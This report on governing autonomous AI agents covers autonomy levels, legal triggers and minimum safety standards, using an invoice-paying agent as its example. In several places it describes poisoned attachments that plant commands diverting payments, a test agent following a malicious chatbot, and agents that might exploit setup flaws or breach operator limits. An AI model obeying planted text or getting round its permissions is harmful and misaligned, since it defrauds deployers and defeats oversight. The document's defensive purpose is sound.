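# Minimum Safety Standards, Capability Disclosure and Independent Audit for Autonomous AI Agents

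## What autonomous AI agents are and which four safeguards are proposed

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model with tools and permissions that let it carry out multi-step tasks by itself. For example, an agent can find a flight, enter the passenger's details and pay for the ticket, while a chatbot only answers questions about flights. Companies use agents to write software, update business records, handle customer support and run research experiments. Because agents act with little human involvement, researchers and lawmakers have proposed four safeguards: minimum safety standards, mandatory disclosure of what an agent can and cannot do, independent audit, and a guaranteed way for people to intervene.

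### The parts of an agent

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, lists four components of an agent. A language model interprets the task and works out what to do. Instructions set the agent's role and limits. Tools let the agent edit files, query databases or control devices, and memory carries information from one step or session to the next. In a flight-booking example from *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), the agent takes the dates from the user's request and the passenger's date of birth from memory, and may need to ask the user only for a credit card number.

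The fifth part, and perhaps the most important for a regulator, is permissions, which are the accounts, passwords and data that the agent may use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, places them between the agent and its tools. For example, an agent may have a tool for sending bank transfers, but its permissions determine which account it can use and how much it can send.

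A firm might use an agent to pay 10,000 invoices over an eight-hour day, an average of one every 2.88 seconds. The agent's model reads each invoice as it arrives by email, and its instructions are to pay only those that match an order. Its tools are the mailbox, the accounting system and the bank's payment service. Its memory holds the suppliers' bank details, and its permissions let it move money out of the firm's account.

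The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent, and these are often different companies. The deployer is the firm, which puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. The user is whoever gives the agent a task, here a clerk in the accounts department. One agent can also be the user of another.

The programs that firms have used for decades to pay bills follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance and an inspector can read. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that in an agent, a language model determines the actions, their order and their number during the task, so two runs on the same task can take different paths. Early steps also affect later ones. For example, a record that the agent retrieves at the start may end up in an email it sends at the end.

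### Levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defined autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. Their scale has five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user. Applied to the invoice agent, it looks like this:

| Level | User's role | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
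| 1 | Operator | The clerk handles each invoice and calls on the agent for help, such as filling in a form |
| 2 | Collaborator | Clerk and agent divide the invoices between them, and the clerk can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but consults the clerk, for example on a disputed bill; the clerk can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent pays by itself and waits for the clerk only when it is stuck or when a payment needs consent |
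| 5 | Observer | The agent pays everything; the clerk can read the log and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it wait for a person before every action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple job. A rule can therefore limit autonomy without limiting the model's capability. But at one payment every 2.88 seconds, supervising an agent at level 1 or 2 would take a large staff, so a firm that bought the agent to save labour has a strong reason to choose level 4 or 5.

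*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to a ten-level scale for remote undersea operation and to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use. It adopts the five levels above and adds that higher ones require stricter controls. Because other scales define their levels differently, a law that referred to "level 3" would have to specify which scale it meant. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale on which "consultant" describes the AI at level 2, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for the human at level 3.

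The level alone is also a poor measure of danger. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that earns money entirely by itself with one that needs a simple approval first, and judge the risks similar if the user can approve the action without scrutiny. A level 5 agent inside a sealed test environment may well be safer than a level 2 agent with the firm's bank password.

### What agents could do by late 2026

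METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures agents by their "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve relating the time a human expert needs for each task to an agent's chance of success. The horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the agent succeeds at a chosen rate. The agent itself may finish much sooner.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations,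 its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Figures from everyday work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish the tasks that the company's own researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Better models may not explain the whole rise, because researchers may have changed what they delegated. Success also depended heavily on the job. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and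 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

Each invoice is a short task, well within the range of current models. To judge whether the invoice agent is safe, the firm needs to know how many of the 10,000 invoices it gets wrong and which ones, and none of the numbers above show that.

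### Why existing rules fit agents badly

Rules for chatbots assume that someone reads the output before anything happens. Staufer, Feng and colleagues point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, that a chatbot typically does harm through a person who acts on its text, for instance by running malicious code it produced, while an agent can do the harm directly. Some business agents start work when an email arrives or a database entry changes, and no person takes part in the task, so a disclaimer on the output is useless. If the invoice agent starts misreading a currency at nine o'clock and the clerk looks at the log at ten, up to 1,250 wrong payments have already gone out.

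Even attentive supervisors have a lot of agent activity to watch. At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Product rules usually attach to a thing with fixed properties, but the same model can be harmless in one agent and dangerous in another, depending on its permissions. An agent that can only draft payments for a clerk to send can at worst produce a bad draft, while one that can send money and change suppliers' bank details can empty the account. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator as a tool, which gives it a great deal of autonomy and very little power to affect anything. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers who rely only on documents about the model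 risk false assurance. Testing a model before release cannot cover every set of permissions that deployers will later give it.

Agents also change after purchase. Test results can become out of date when the developer replaces the model, someone connects a new tool or the deployer rewrites the instructions. Memory can alter an agent's behaviour even without an update. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a poisoned attachment, a file in which an attacker has planted false information or commands. An agent that reads the file, acts on it and remembers it has a persistent fault. In the invoice agent, the planted text might be a new account number for a regular supplier, and every later payment to that supplier would go to the attacker.

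Blame for those payments would be hard to assign. The developer supplied a model that followed the planted text, the deployer gave it the power to change account numbers, and the clerk may have approved the change without looking closely. Staufer and colleagues studied HubSpot's Breeze, a platform where businesses build agents from templates, and called these agents a joint product that neither HubSpot nor the business fully controls. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model. Toolkits for building agents leave similar gaps. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK comes with permission controls, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* leaves it to the deployer to record where data came from and to narrow permissions when one agent passes work to another.

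### The four safeguards

Minimum safety standards are requirements that every covered agent or company must meet. They address a failure of competition. Protections cost money and can slow an agent down, and buyers can seldom tell whether they are present, so a developer that omits them can undercut one that doesn't. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading agents, offers examples of possible requirements. One is that an agent's credentials should give it access only to what its current task requires, which would keep the invoice agent out of the payroll. Another is that the model should receive outside text as data, never as instructions, which would make some poisoned attachments less effective. Whoever writes such standards needs to know what agents can do, and developers hold much of that knowledge. Someone must also inspect the agents, or companies can ignore the standard at little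 risk.

Mandatory disclosure requires companies to report what an agent can do, where it fails and how they tested it, often in a published report called a system card. It is meant to keep people from granting an agent permissions without knowing the risks. The firm in the example would want to know how often the agent pays forged invoices before giving it access to the bank, but Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 products they studied. Disclosure needs a common standard for what to report, because nobody can compare results when companies pick their own tests. Someone outside the company also needs enough access to check whether the report is true.

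An independent audit provides that reader, an outside body that checks a company's safety claims and practices against a stated standard. Self-reporting creates a conflict of interest because a developer that wants to sell an agent has reason to run only the tests that flatter it. Without a standard, an auditor can offer only an opinion, and if it cannot publish its evidence, the public has to take its conclusions on trust. The second problem arose in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

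The two main forms of human intervention are approval checkpoints, where the agent must wait for a person's consent, and stop functions, which halt the agent and withdraw its access. Standards, disclosure and audits apply mostly before an agent goes into service or at intervals afterwards, while intervention deals with problems that arise despite them. According to the September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

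Having the controls does not guarantee that they work. Feng and colleagues worry that users who have stopped paying attention will approve whatever they are shown, and stopping the invoice agent does not recover money it has already sent. The standard therefore has to specify what a checkpoint or stop function must achieve. The developer must disclose to the deployer which actions the agent will pause for, and an auditor must test the stop function.

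Feng and colleagues' proposal, the autonomy certificate, draws on all four safeguards. A developer would give an outside body a working agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent stays at or below a given level of autonomy. The body would run private tests and, if the agent passed, certify the highest level at which it may operate with those tools and in that environment. For the invoice firm, the certificate would show what part the clerk still plays, but not how often the agent pays the wrong supplier. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or environment changed, with a quicker review for minor updates. If the developer and deployer both alter the agent every few weeks, the certifying body would have to work very fast, or the certificate would mostly describe an agent no longer in use.

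## Which agents the rules cover

Every AI law needs a trigger, a fact about a model, a company or an agent that brings the law's duties into force. The six main candidates are the computing power used to train the model, the company's revenue, the field in which the agent works, its autonomy, its permissions, and the kinds of action it takes. The EU AI Act and the US state laws on frontier models rely mostly on compute, revenue and field of use. An agent built on a modest model can therefore hold the password to a company's bank account and still fall outside these laws' strictest rules.

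### Model rules and agent rules

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks, and is also an AI system, so the rules for both can apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two sets of rules can bind different companies. If a software company builds the invoice agent on someone else's model, the model's developer is responsible for the model and the software company is responsible for the agent. The Act calls both of them "providers". The invoice firm, as deployer, also has duties if the agent is high-risk.

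A rule for AI models can address a danger that every agent built on a model would share, such as skill at breaking into computers, without repeating the work for each agent. But the model's developer does not know which bank accounts those agents will be able to access. A rule for deployed agents can take their access into account, though it has to cover far more companies.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 regulation that amended the Act, makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the model, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If OpenAI sold an invoice agent, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would normally supervise an invoice agent that a software company had built on the same model.

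### Training compute and revenue

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below this threshold by splitting the training into stages. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have heavier duties than smaller ones.

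New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, and their laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). KPMG expects that only a few companies meet the thresholds now but that the number could grow quickly by 2030.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and secure it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

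A company that adapts another developer's model rarely takes on the model duties. The Commission's guidelines treat the company as the provider of a new model only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, probably far more than anyone would use to train a model to read invoices. Nannini and colleagues note that the one-third rule is not binding and that critics find it both too broad and too narrow. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, instead had a fixed threshold, which a California State Assembly analysis gives as 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model.

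A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, which makes it a convenient trigger, but outsiders have trouble checking the figure. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports on an open letter from civil society groups and researchers who want the EU to build the capacity to verify the compute figures developers report.

Revenue is easier to check, but it indicates which companies can afford to comply, not which are dangerous. A new company could use investors' money to train a frontier model and have only the lighter duties while its revenue was small. If its revenue first passed $500 million in 2027, the heavier duties would start in 2028.

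Both thresholds measure the compute used to train a model, not what an agent is allowed to do. Suppose a model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, half the EU figure and a twentieth of the American one, and the invoice firm gives it access to the mailbox, supplier records and bank login. A malicious attachment could then divert a supplier's payments to a thief, yet the model is below both thresholds. Now suppose a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations only drafts payments for a clerk to send. Its developer is above the compute threshold in the EU and all three states, even though the agent cannot send money itself.

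The state laws are aimed at catastrophes, which they define as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so they are not meant to address a loss such as one emptied account.

### Field of use under the EU AI Act

For AI systems, the EU Act relies mainly on the field of use. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else, which the Act leaves unregulated. The rules for general-purpose models stand beside these tiers. The timetable after the Omnibus is as follows:

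| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
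| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The two high-risk dates were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, attributes the change to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

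Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The law firm Cooley adds that a provider may keep selling new copies of an unchanged type. Few agents stay unchanged for long, so their exemption will depend largely on whether regulators count replacing the model or adding a tool as a significant change.

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the specific uses listed under each area count as high-risk. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while one that summarises meetings is not, even if both run on the same model. Paying suppliers' bills is not on the list. Nannini and colleagues find that an agent much like the one in the example becomes high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness.

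Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent that scores a private person's credit is high-risk, but one that scores a company from its balance sheet is not. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural work, such as sorting documents into folders, but not if the system profiles people. Linked agents count as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a hiring decision among five small agents.

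A provider's description of its product also affects the class. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system marketed for almost any purpose would count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its manuals, contracts and advertising. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that this "may set a high bar", since many providers advertise uses in recruitment or public administration. The guidelines are non-binding, but a company selling a general office agent already has to choose between blocking the listed uses and preparing for the high-risk rules.

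The buyer can also make an agent high-risk by changing its purpose. If the invoice firm connects its agent to customers' personal finances and has it decide who may buy on credit, the firm takes on the provider's duties. The software company must then hand over technical documents, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system. Most software companies will probably specify this, and a firm that ignores the restriction would have to meet the provider's duties without their help.

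### Autonomy, permissions and actions

Autonomy has little effect on whether these laws apply. The EU definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy", which covers every level on Feng and colleagues' scale. The European Commission also says that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because the reviewer does not change the system's purpose. Human oversight is already one of the duties for high-risk systems. This closes a loophole, but it also puts a firm whose clerk checks every credit decision in the same class as one whose clerk approves them all without checking.

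A trigger based on autonomy would cover agents that run unattended, even harmless ones such as Feng and colleagues' agent with only a calculator. It would miss a closely supervised agent that can do great damage if its supervisor looks away for a minute.

An agent's permissions are a more direct measure of the danger, but neither the EU Act nor the three state laws use them as a general trigger for coverage. Nannini and colleagues come closest to making a case for doing so. They advise providers to start with a full list of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They intend the list to help identify which existing laws apply, but a regulator could also use it to set the scope of a new one.

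Some laws already depend on what an agent does. If the invoice agent emails a supplier's employee about a disputed bill, the EU Act's transparency rules require that the employee can tell it is an AI. Data protection law applies if invoices name individuals, and payments law may apply if the agent can access payment services. These rules apply regardless of the model's size, but they tend to cover single actions. This is a weakness because an agent can commit theft by combining routine actions, such as changing an account number and then paying a bill.

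### The invoice agent under each trigger

In the table, a software company has built the agent on a model that exceeds both American thresholds. A firm in the EU has bought the agent and is considering two new permissions for it.

| Trigger | Is the agent covered now? | Who bears the duty | If it may change suppliers' bank details | If it may grant credit to private customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
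| Training compute | Only its model | Model developer | No change | No change |
| Revenue | Only its model | Model developer | No change | No change |
| Field of use | No, not high-risk | Nobody | No change | High-risk from 2 December 2027; the firm becomes the provider if it changed the purpose itself |
| Autonomy | Not under these laws; yes under a rule for level 4 and above | Software company, if the rule followed Feng and colleagues' certificate | No change if the level stays the same | No change if the level stays the same |
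| Permissions | Not under these laws; yes under a rule for agents that can move money | The firm, which grants the permissions | Stricter duties | Stricter duties |
| Kind of action | Partly, for messages to people and personal data | Software company for transparency, mainly the firm for personal data | Little change | More duties on personal data |

The power to change bank details, which the poisoned attachment needs, leaves the agent's position under the existing triggers almost untouched.

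### How wide the scope should be

One argument for a narrow scope is the cost of compliance. California's legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The Omnibus notes that most EU companies are small or medium-sized, and it extends some of the relief they receive to slightly larger firms. A rule for every agent that can send an email would cover much of the economy, including firms with no compliance staff.

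Narrow rules can also be more predictable. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. A deployer can change an agent's permissions in a few minutes, so if coverage depended on permissions, a firm might acquire new legal duties through a minor change in settings.

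But the same legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future. The modest model in the example is already dangerous enough to cause ordinary losses, such as theft from a company account. Permissions also have practical advantages over training compute as a trigger. An auditor can read them in the settings of the bank account or the mailbox, whereas training compute is known mainly to the developer. A permissions trigger also lets a firm lighten its duties by removing a power the agent does not need, which makes the agent safer, while a compute threshold gives the firm no reason to do this.

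A rule that exempts agents with low payment limits would have to cap the daily total, because an agent limited to €1,000 per payment could still send €10 million a day by making 10,000 payments. The limit would also have to cover linked agents together, as the Commission's draft does for high-risk uses. Otherwise, a firm could avoid the rules by having one agent edit the bank details and another send the money.

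On balance, compute is a reasonable trigger for duties on model developers but a poor one for duties on deployers. A better trigger for deployers would be a short list of powers an agent might hold, such as moving money above a daily total or changing the records that determine who gets paid. Small firms could start with simple duties, such as a spending cap and a log. The cost is unknown because neither the EU nor the three states have tried this approach. Discussion at EU level has barely begun. According to Uuk, members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents in November 2026 as a possible subject for future advice.

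## What minimum safety standards require

Once a law defines which agents it covers, it must set minimum standards for them. These standards can prescribe an agent's features, the results it must achieve, or the steps its company must take before release. The main official texts largely agree on the technical protections an agent needs, including its own login credentials and logs that nobody can alter. Most of those texts were still voluntary in December 2026.

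### Design, performance and process standards

A design standard prescribes a feature. For example, a rule might require every agent to have its own identity, meaning an account and credentials that no person or other agent uses. The invoice firm or an auditor can check this by looking at the list of accounts in the firm's bank and accounting system. But a firm can follow the rule's wording and still defeat its purpose, for instance by giving the agent's account full administrator rights.

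A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method to the company. It might require that the agent send no more than one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, which would still allow the firm one wrong payment a day. Checking this takes a large set of realistic invoices that the developer has never seen, because a developer that knows the test can train the agent to pass it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to offer tests with exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Even with secret test data, a developer can raise its score by defining "wrong account" narrowly or by having the agent pass every difficult invoice to the clerk.

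A process standard requires the company to follow a procedure, such as assessing risks before release. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives an example in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Before the software company Dayos let an agent handle its internal IT requests, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

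An auditor can check a process standard by reading the records and interviewing staff, but needs judgement to tell a real assessment from one written after the company had decided to release an agent. Process standards are probably the easiest to satisfy on paper, since a company can reuse one template for every agent it sells.

For a small deployer, design standards are the most practical minimum because a firm without AI specialists can verify them. But they have little bearing on accuracy, since an agent whose credentials are set up correctly can still misread a currency.

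### Identity and authorisation

Authentication establishes which agent is making a request, and authorisation determines what that agent may do. Many people skip both steps by giving an agent their own password. NIST's blog post on agent identity, *Back to the Future* (2026), criticises this habit. If the invoice agent logs in as the clerk, the bank's records show the clerk making every payment, and an investigator can't tell which ones the agent made. Giving the agent a separate identity also lets the firm cut it off without locking out the clerk.

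IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. It also recommends that a person, a department or a supervising agent be answerable for each agent, and that a central register list every agent and its permissions. The register is meant to prevent "agent sprawl", in which a company loses track of its agents. Without a register, an invoice agent that the company stopped using last year might still have a working bank login.

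Developers often give agents an API key, a long-lived password for software. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and NIST notes that companies often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A safer credential expires soon after the task and works only for a particular service. Some systems also make the sender prove that it holds a second, private key, so a thief who copies only the credential cannot use it.

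These methods work less well when agents delegate to one another. If the invoice agent starts three helper agents, each needs some of its authority, and someone must be able to trace every payment back to the person who permitted it. An OpenID Foundation paper on agent identity (South, 2025) lists delegated authority among the long-term problems. NIST's identity project will begin with agents inside companies, where the owner controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so it would not initially help the firm identify an agent that writes to it on behalf of a supplier.

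### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. IMDA advises companies to enforce this outside the model. A model instructed to "never change bank details" may still change them if an attachment contains a planted command. If the accounting system blocks such changes from the agent's account, the command fails even when the model follows it. Nannini and colleagues likewise argue that agents under the EU AI Act need privilege limits enforced outside the model.

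IMDA adds that a user should not be able to give an agent more authority than the user has. For example, a clerk who may not change suppliers' bank details should not be able to authorize the invoice agent to change them. Permissions should also expire, and the agent should not be able to transfer them.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, applies these ideas to an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and sets a limit on the total it may transfer. Salaries and account numbers stay inside protected hardware, and the agent receives only reference codes. The hardware checks every action against the credential, and blocks and logs any that the credential doesn't allow. The limit is the total of base salaries plus a margin, so an overpayment smaller than the margin could still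 pass that check.

Permissions are harder to set for work that is less predictable than payroll. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent keeps stopping to ask for more, and its user may start to approve every request without reading it. NIST warns that even a strictly limited agent may get around its permissions by exploiting a software flaw or picking up a forgotten password, so a company has to secure its other accounts as well.

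### Isolation during tests

An agent under test can do real damage if it is connected to real systems. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies use "super intelligence" to mean AI.

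Under these practices, a developer runs the agent on single-use machines where possible, so that nothing the agent leaves behind can affect a later test. The agent may connect only to approved addresses, through a gateway that staff monitor. The developer also restricts the channels through which the agent could copy a model or coordinate with other agents. The developer should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup, and should attack its own controls before relying on them.

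The practices are meant to prevent what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. The definition excludes actions induced by an attacker. If a poisoned attachment led the invoice agent to pay a thief, the planted command would count as an instruction and the payment would not be a control incident. The firm would still lose the money, so a standard for deployers would need a wider definition.

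Isolation also makes tests less realistic. IMDA wants test conditions to match real ones as closely as possible, but warns against giving an agent tools too early if they affect the outside world. A simulated bank that accepts every payment would keep the firm's money safe, but it would not show what the agent does when a real bank rejects one. The agent might try again and pay the supplier twice.

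### Tamper-resistant logs

A log records what an agent did, when, and under which identity. To make it tamper-resistant, a company can store it where the agent has no permission to write or delete. The company can also add a short code to each entry, calculated from the previous entry, so that if someone changes an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. These measures make it difficult for an attacker, a dishonest employee or the agent itself to hide a payment. IMDA recommends that nobody be able to delete the records of an agent's failures.

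Booth and colleagues ask how a log could capture an agent's intent as well as its actions, and how to connect both to a person's authorisation. IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so a log is better evidence of what the agent did than of why. Tamper resistance also can't restore something the system never recorded, so a standard has to list the events to log. For the invoice agent, these would include every change to a supplier's account number.

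### Testing before deployment and monitoring after it

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes its task, follows the company's procedures, uses the right tools with the right inputs, and copes with errors. Testers should examine the whole sequence of steps, because an agent could pay an invoice correctly after looking through payroll records it had no reason to open. They should also repeat each test, since an agent can respond differently to the same input.

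Such tests can find faults that a check of the final answer would miss. Google and three Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one trial, an agent filled in applications for social assistance and in many cases included personal details the application did not need. The testers read the agent's recorded reasoning and found that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on all the information it had. In another trial, a malicious chatbot told the agent to visit arbitrary web addresses, and the agent sometimes did.

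In another test, the consultancy Knovel Engineering looked for leaks in an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a property company. Its testers logged in as users with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions about other parts of the business, such as a hotel's revenue. They then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. The invoice firm could use the same method to check whether a warehouse worker can get salary figures from its agent.

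Monitoring is meant to catch failures that testing misses. Software tracks the agent's actions and raises an alert if, for example, the agent tries to open a forbidden system or calls the same tool too many times. If a person took ten minutes to respond, the invoice agent would make about 208 more payments, so a serious alert has to pause the agent automatically.

A gradual release limits harm while the company learns. When GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced AI coding assistants in October 2025, it allowed only its own staff to use them, and only for low-risk systems. It also barred the assistants from connecting to external tool servers. It built central logging and a list of approved connections before widening access.

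Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the EU's AI Act if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. Monitoring may therefore determine whether a company can sell the agent in the EU.

### What Singapore, the United States and Europe ask for

Singapore has published the fullest guidance. Its digital ministry (MDDI) announced the first version in January 2026, and *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the framework as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies deploying agents. IMDA issued version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it again in June. The framework covers all six protections above, but as guidance. It usually says that organisations "should consider" a measure, so a company could claim to have followed it after considering every measure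 and adopting none.

The United States is further from a complete standard. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published in February 2026, NIST promised to support industry-led standards, openly developed protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury reported that NIST would also hold listening sessions with finance, health care and education. NIST's later publications include the August blog post on identity and, in October, the joint practices with the NSA and CISA. Booth (2026) continued the identity series that month in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. On 9 December, NIST (2026) sought comment on a draft successor to its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing AI risks. None of these sets a minimum that an agent must meet. The identity project is due to end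 in a practice guide with worked examples.

European standards have the closest connection to binding law. At the European Commission's request, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for high-risk AI systems. These cover quality management, risk management, data quality, bias, accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, logging, transparency and human oversight. According to Nannini and colleagues, none of the drafts treats agents as a separate category, but several deal with features of agents. For example, the risk management draft requires providers to take a system's autonomy into account. The Future Society, a nonprofit that Nannini and colleagues cite, expected the standards to fall short on the risks from agents.

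The quality management standard, EN 18286, was finished first. EVS, the Estonian standards body, says it gives companies a clearer way to show that they comply with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. EN 18286 is a process standard, so a company could follow it carefully and still sell an agent that makes too many mistakes.

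| Text | Whom it addresses | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary |
| NIST's agent initiative | Industry and researchers | Voluntary |
| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Voluntary |
| EN 18286 on quality management | Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU | Voluntary, but an officially recognised way to meet a legal duty that starts in December 2027 |
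| Draft European standards | Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU | None until publication and official recognition |

### How a voluntary standard becomes obligatory

The EU gives companies a legal benefit for following certain AI standards instead of directly requiring them to do so. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks whether a finished standard accurately reflects the AI Act and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". EN 18286 gained this status on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation.

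A provider may still comply another way, but it must then make its own case that its method is good enough. Most will probably find it cheaper to follow the standard. But the invoice agent is not high-risk, so its seller is under no pressure to follow the standard.

Procurement rules can cover products that the law does not. A ministry buying an invoice agent can require separate credentials and tamper-resistant logs in its tender. If the ministry is a large enough customer, the developer may well add these features for all its customers, since maintaining two versions costs money.

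A private buyer can do the same by contract. Singapore's IMDA suggests terms on security, performance and data protection, and advises buyers to ask vendors for a separate identity for each agent and a log of its tool calls. Once the vendor signs a contract that includes these recommendations, the buyer can enforce them in court. This method depends on the buyer's bargaining power. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, can restrict outside vendors' agents by default to those vendors' own software, but a small firm often has to accept the standard terms or go without the product.

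### A federal minimum for developers' safety frameworks

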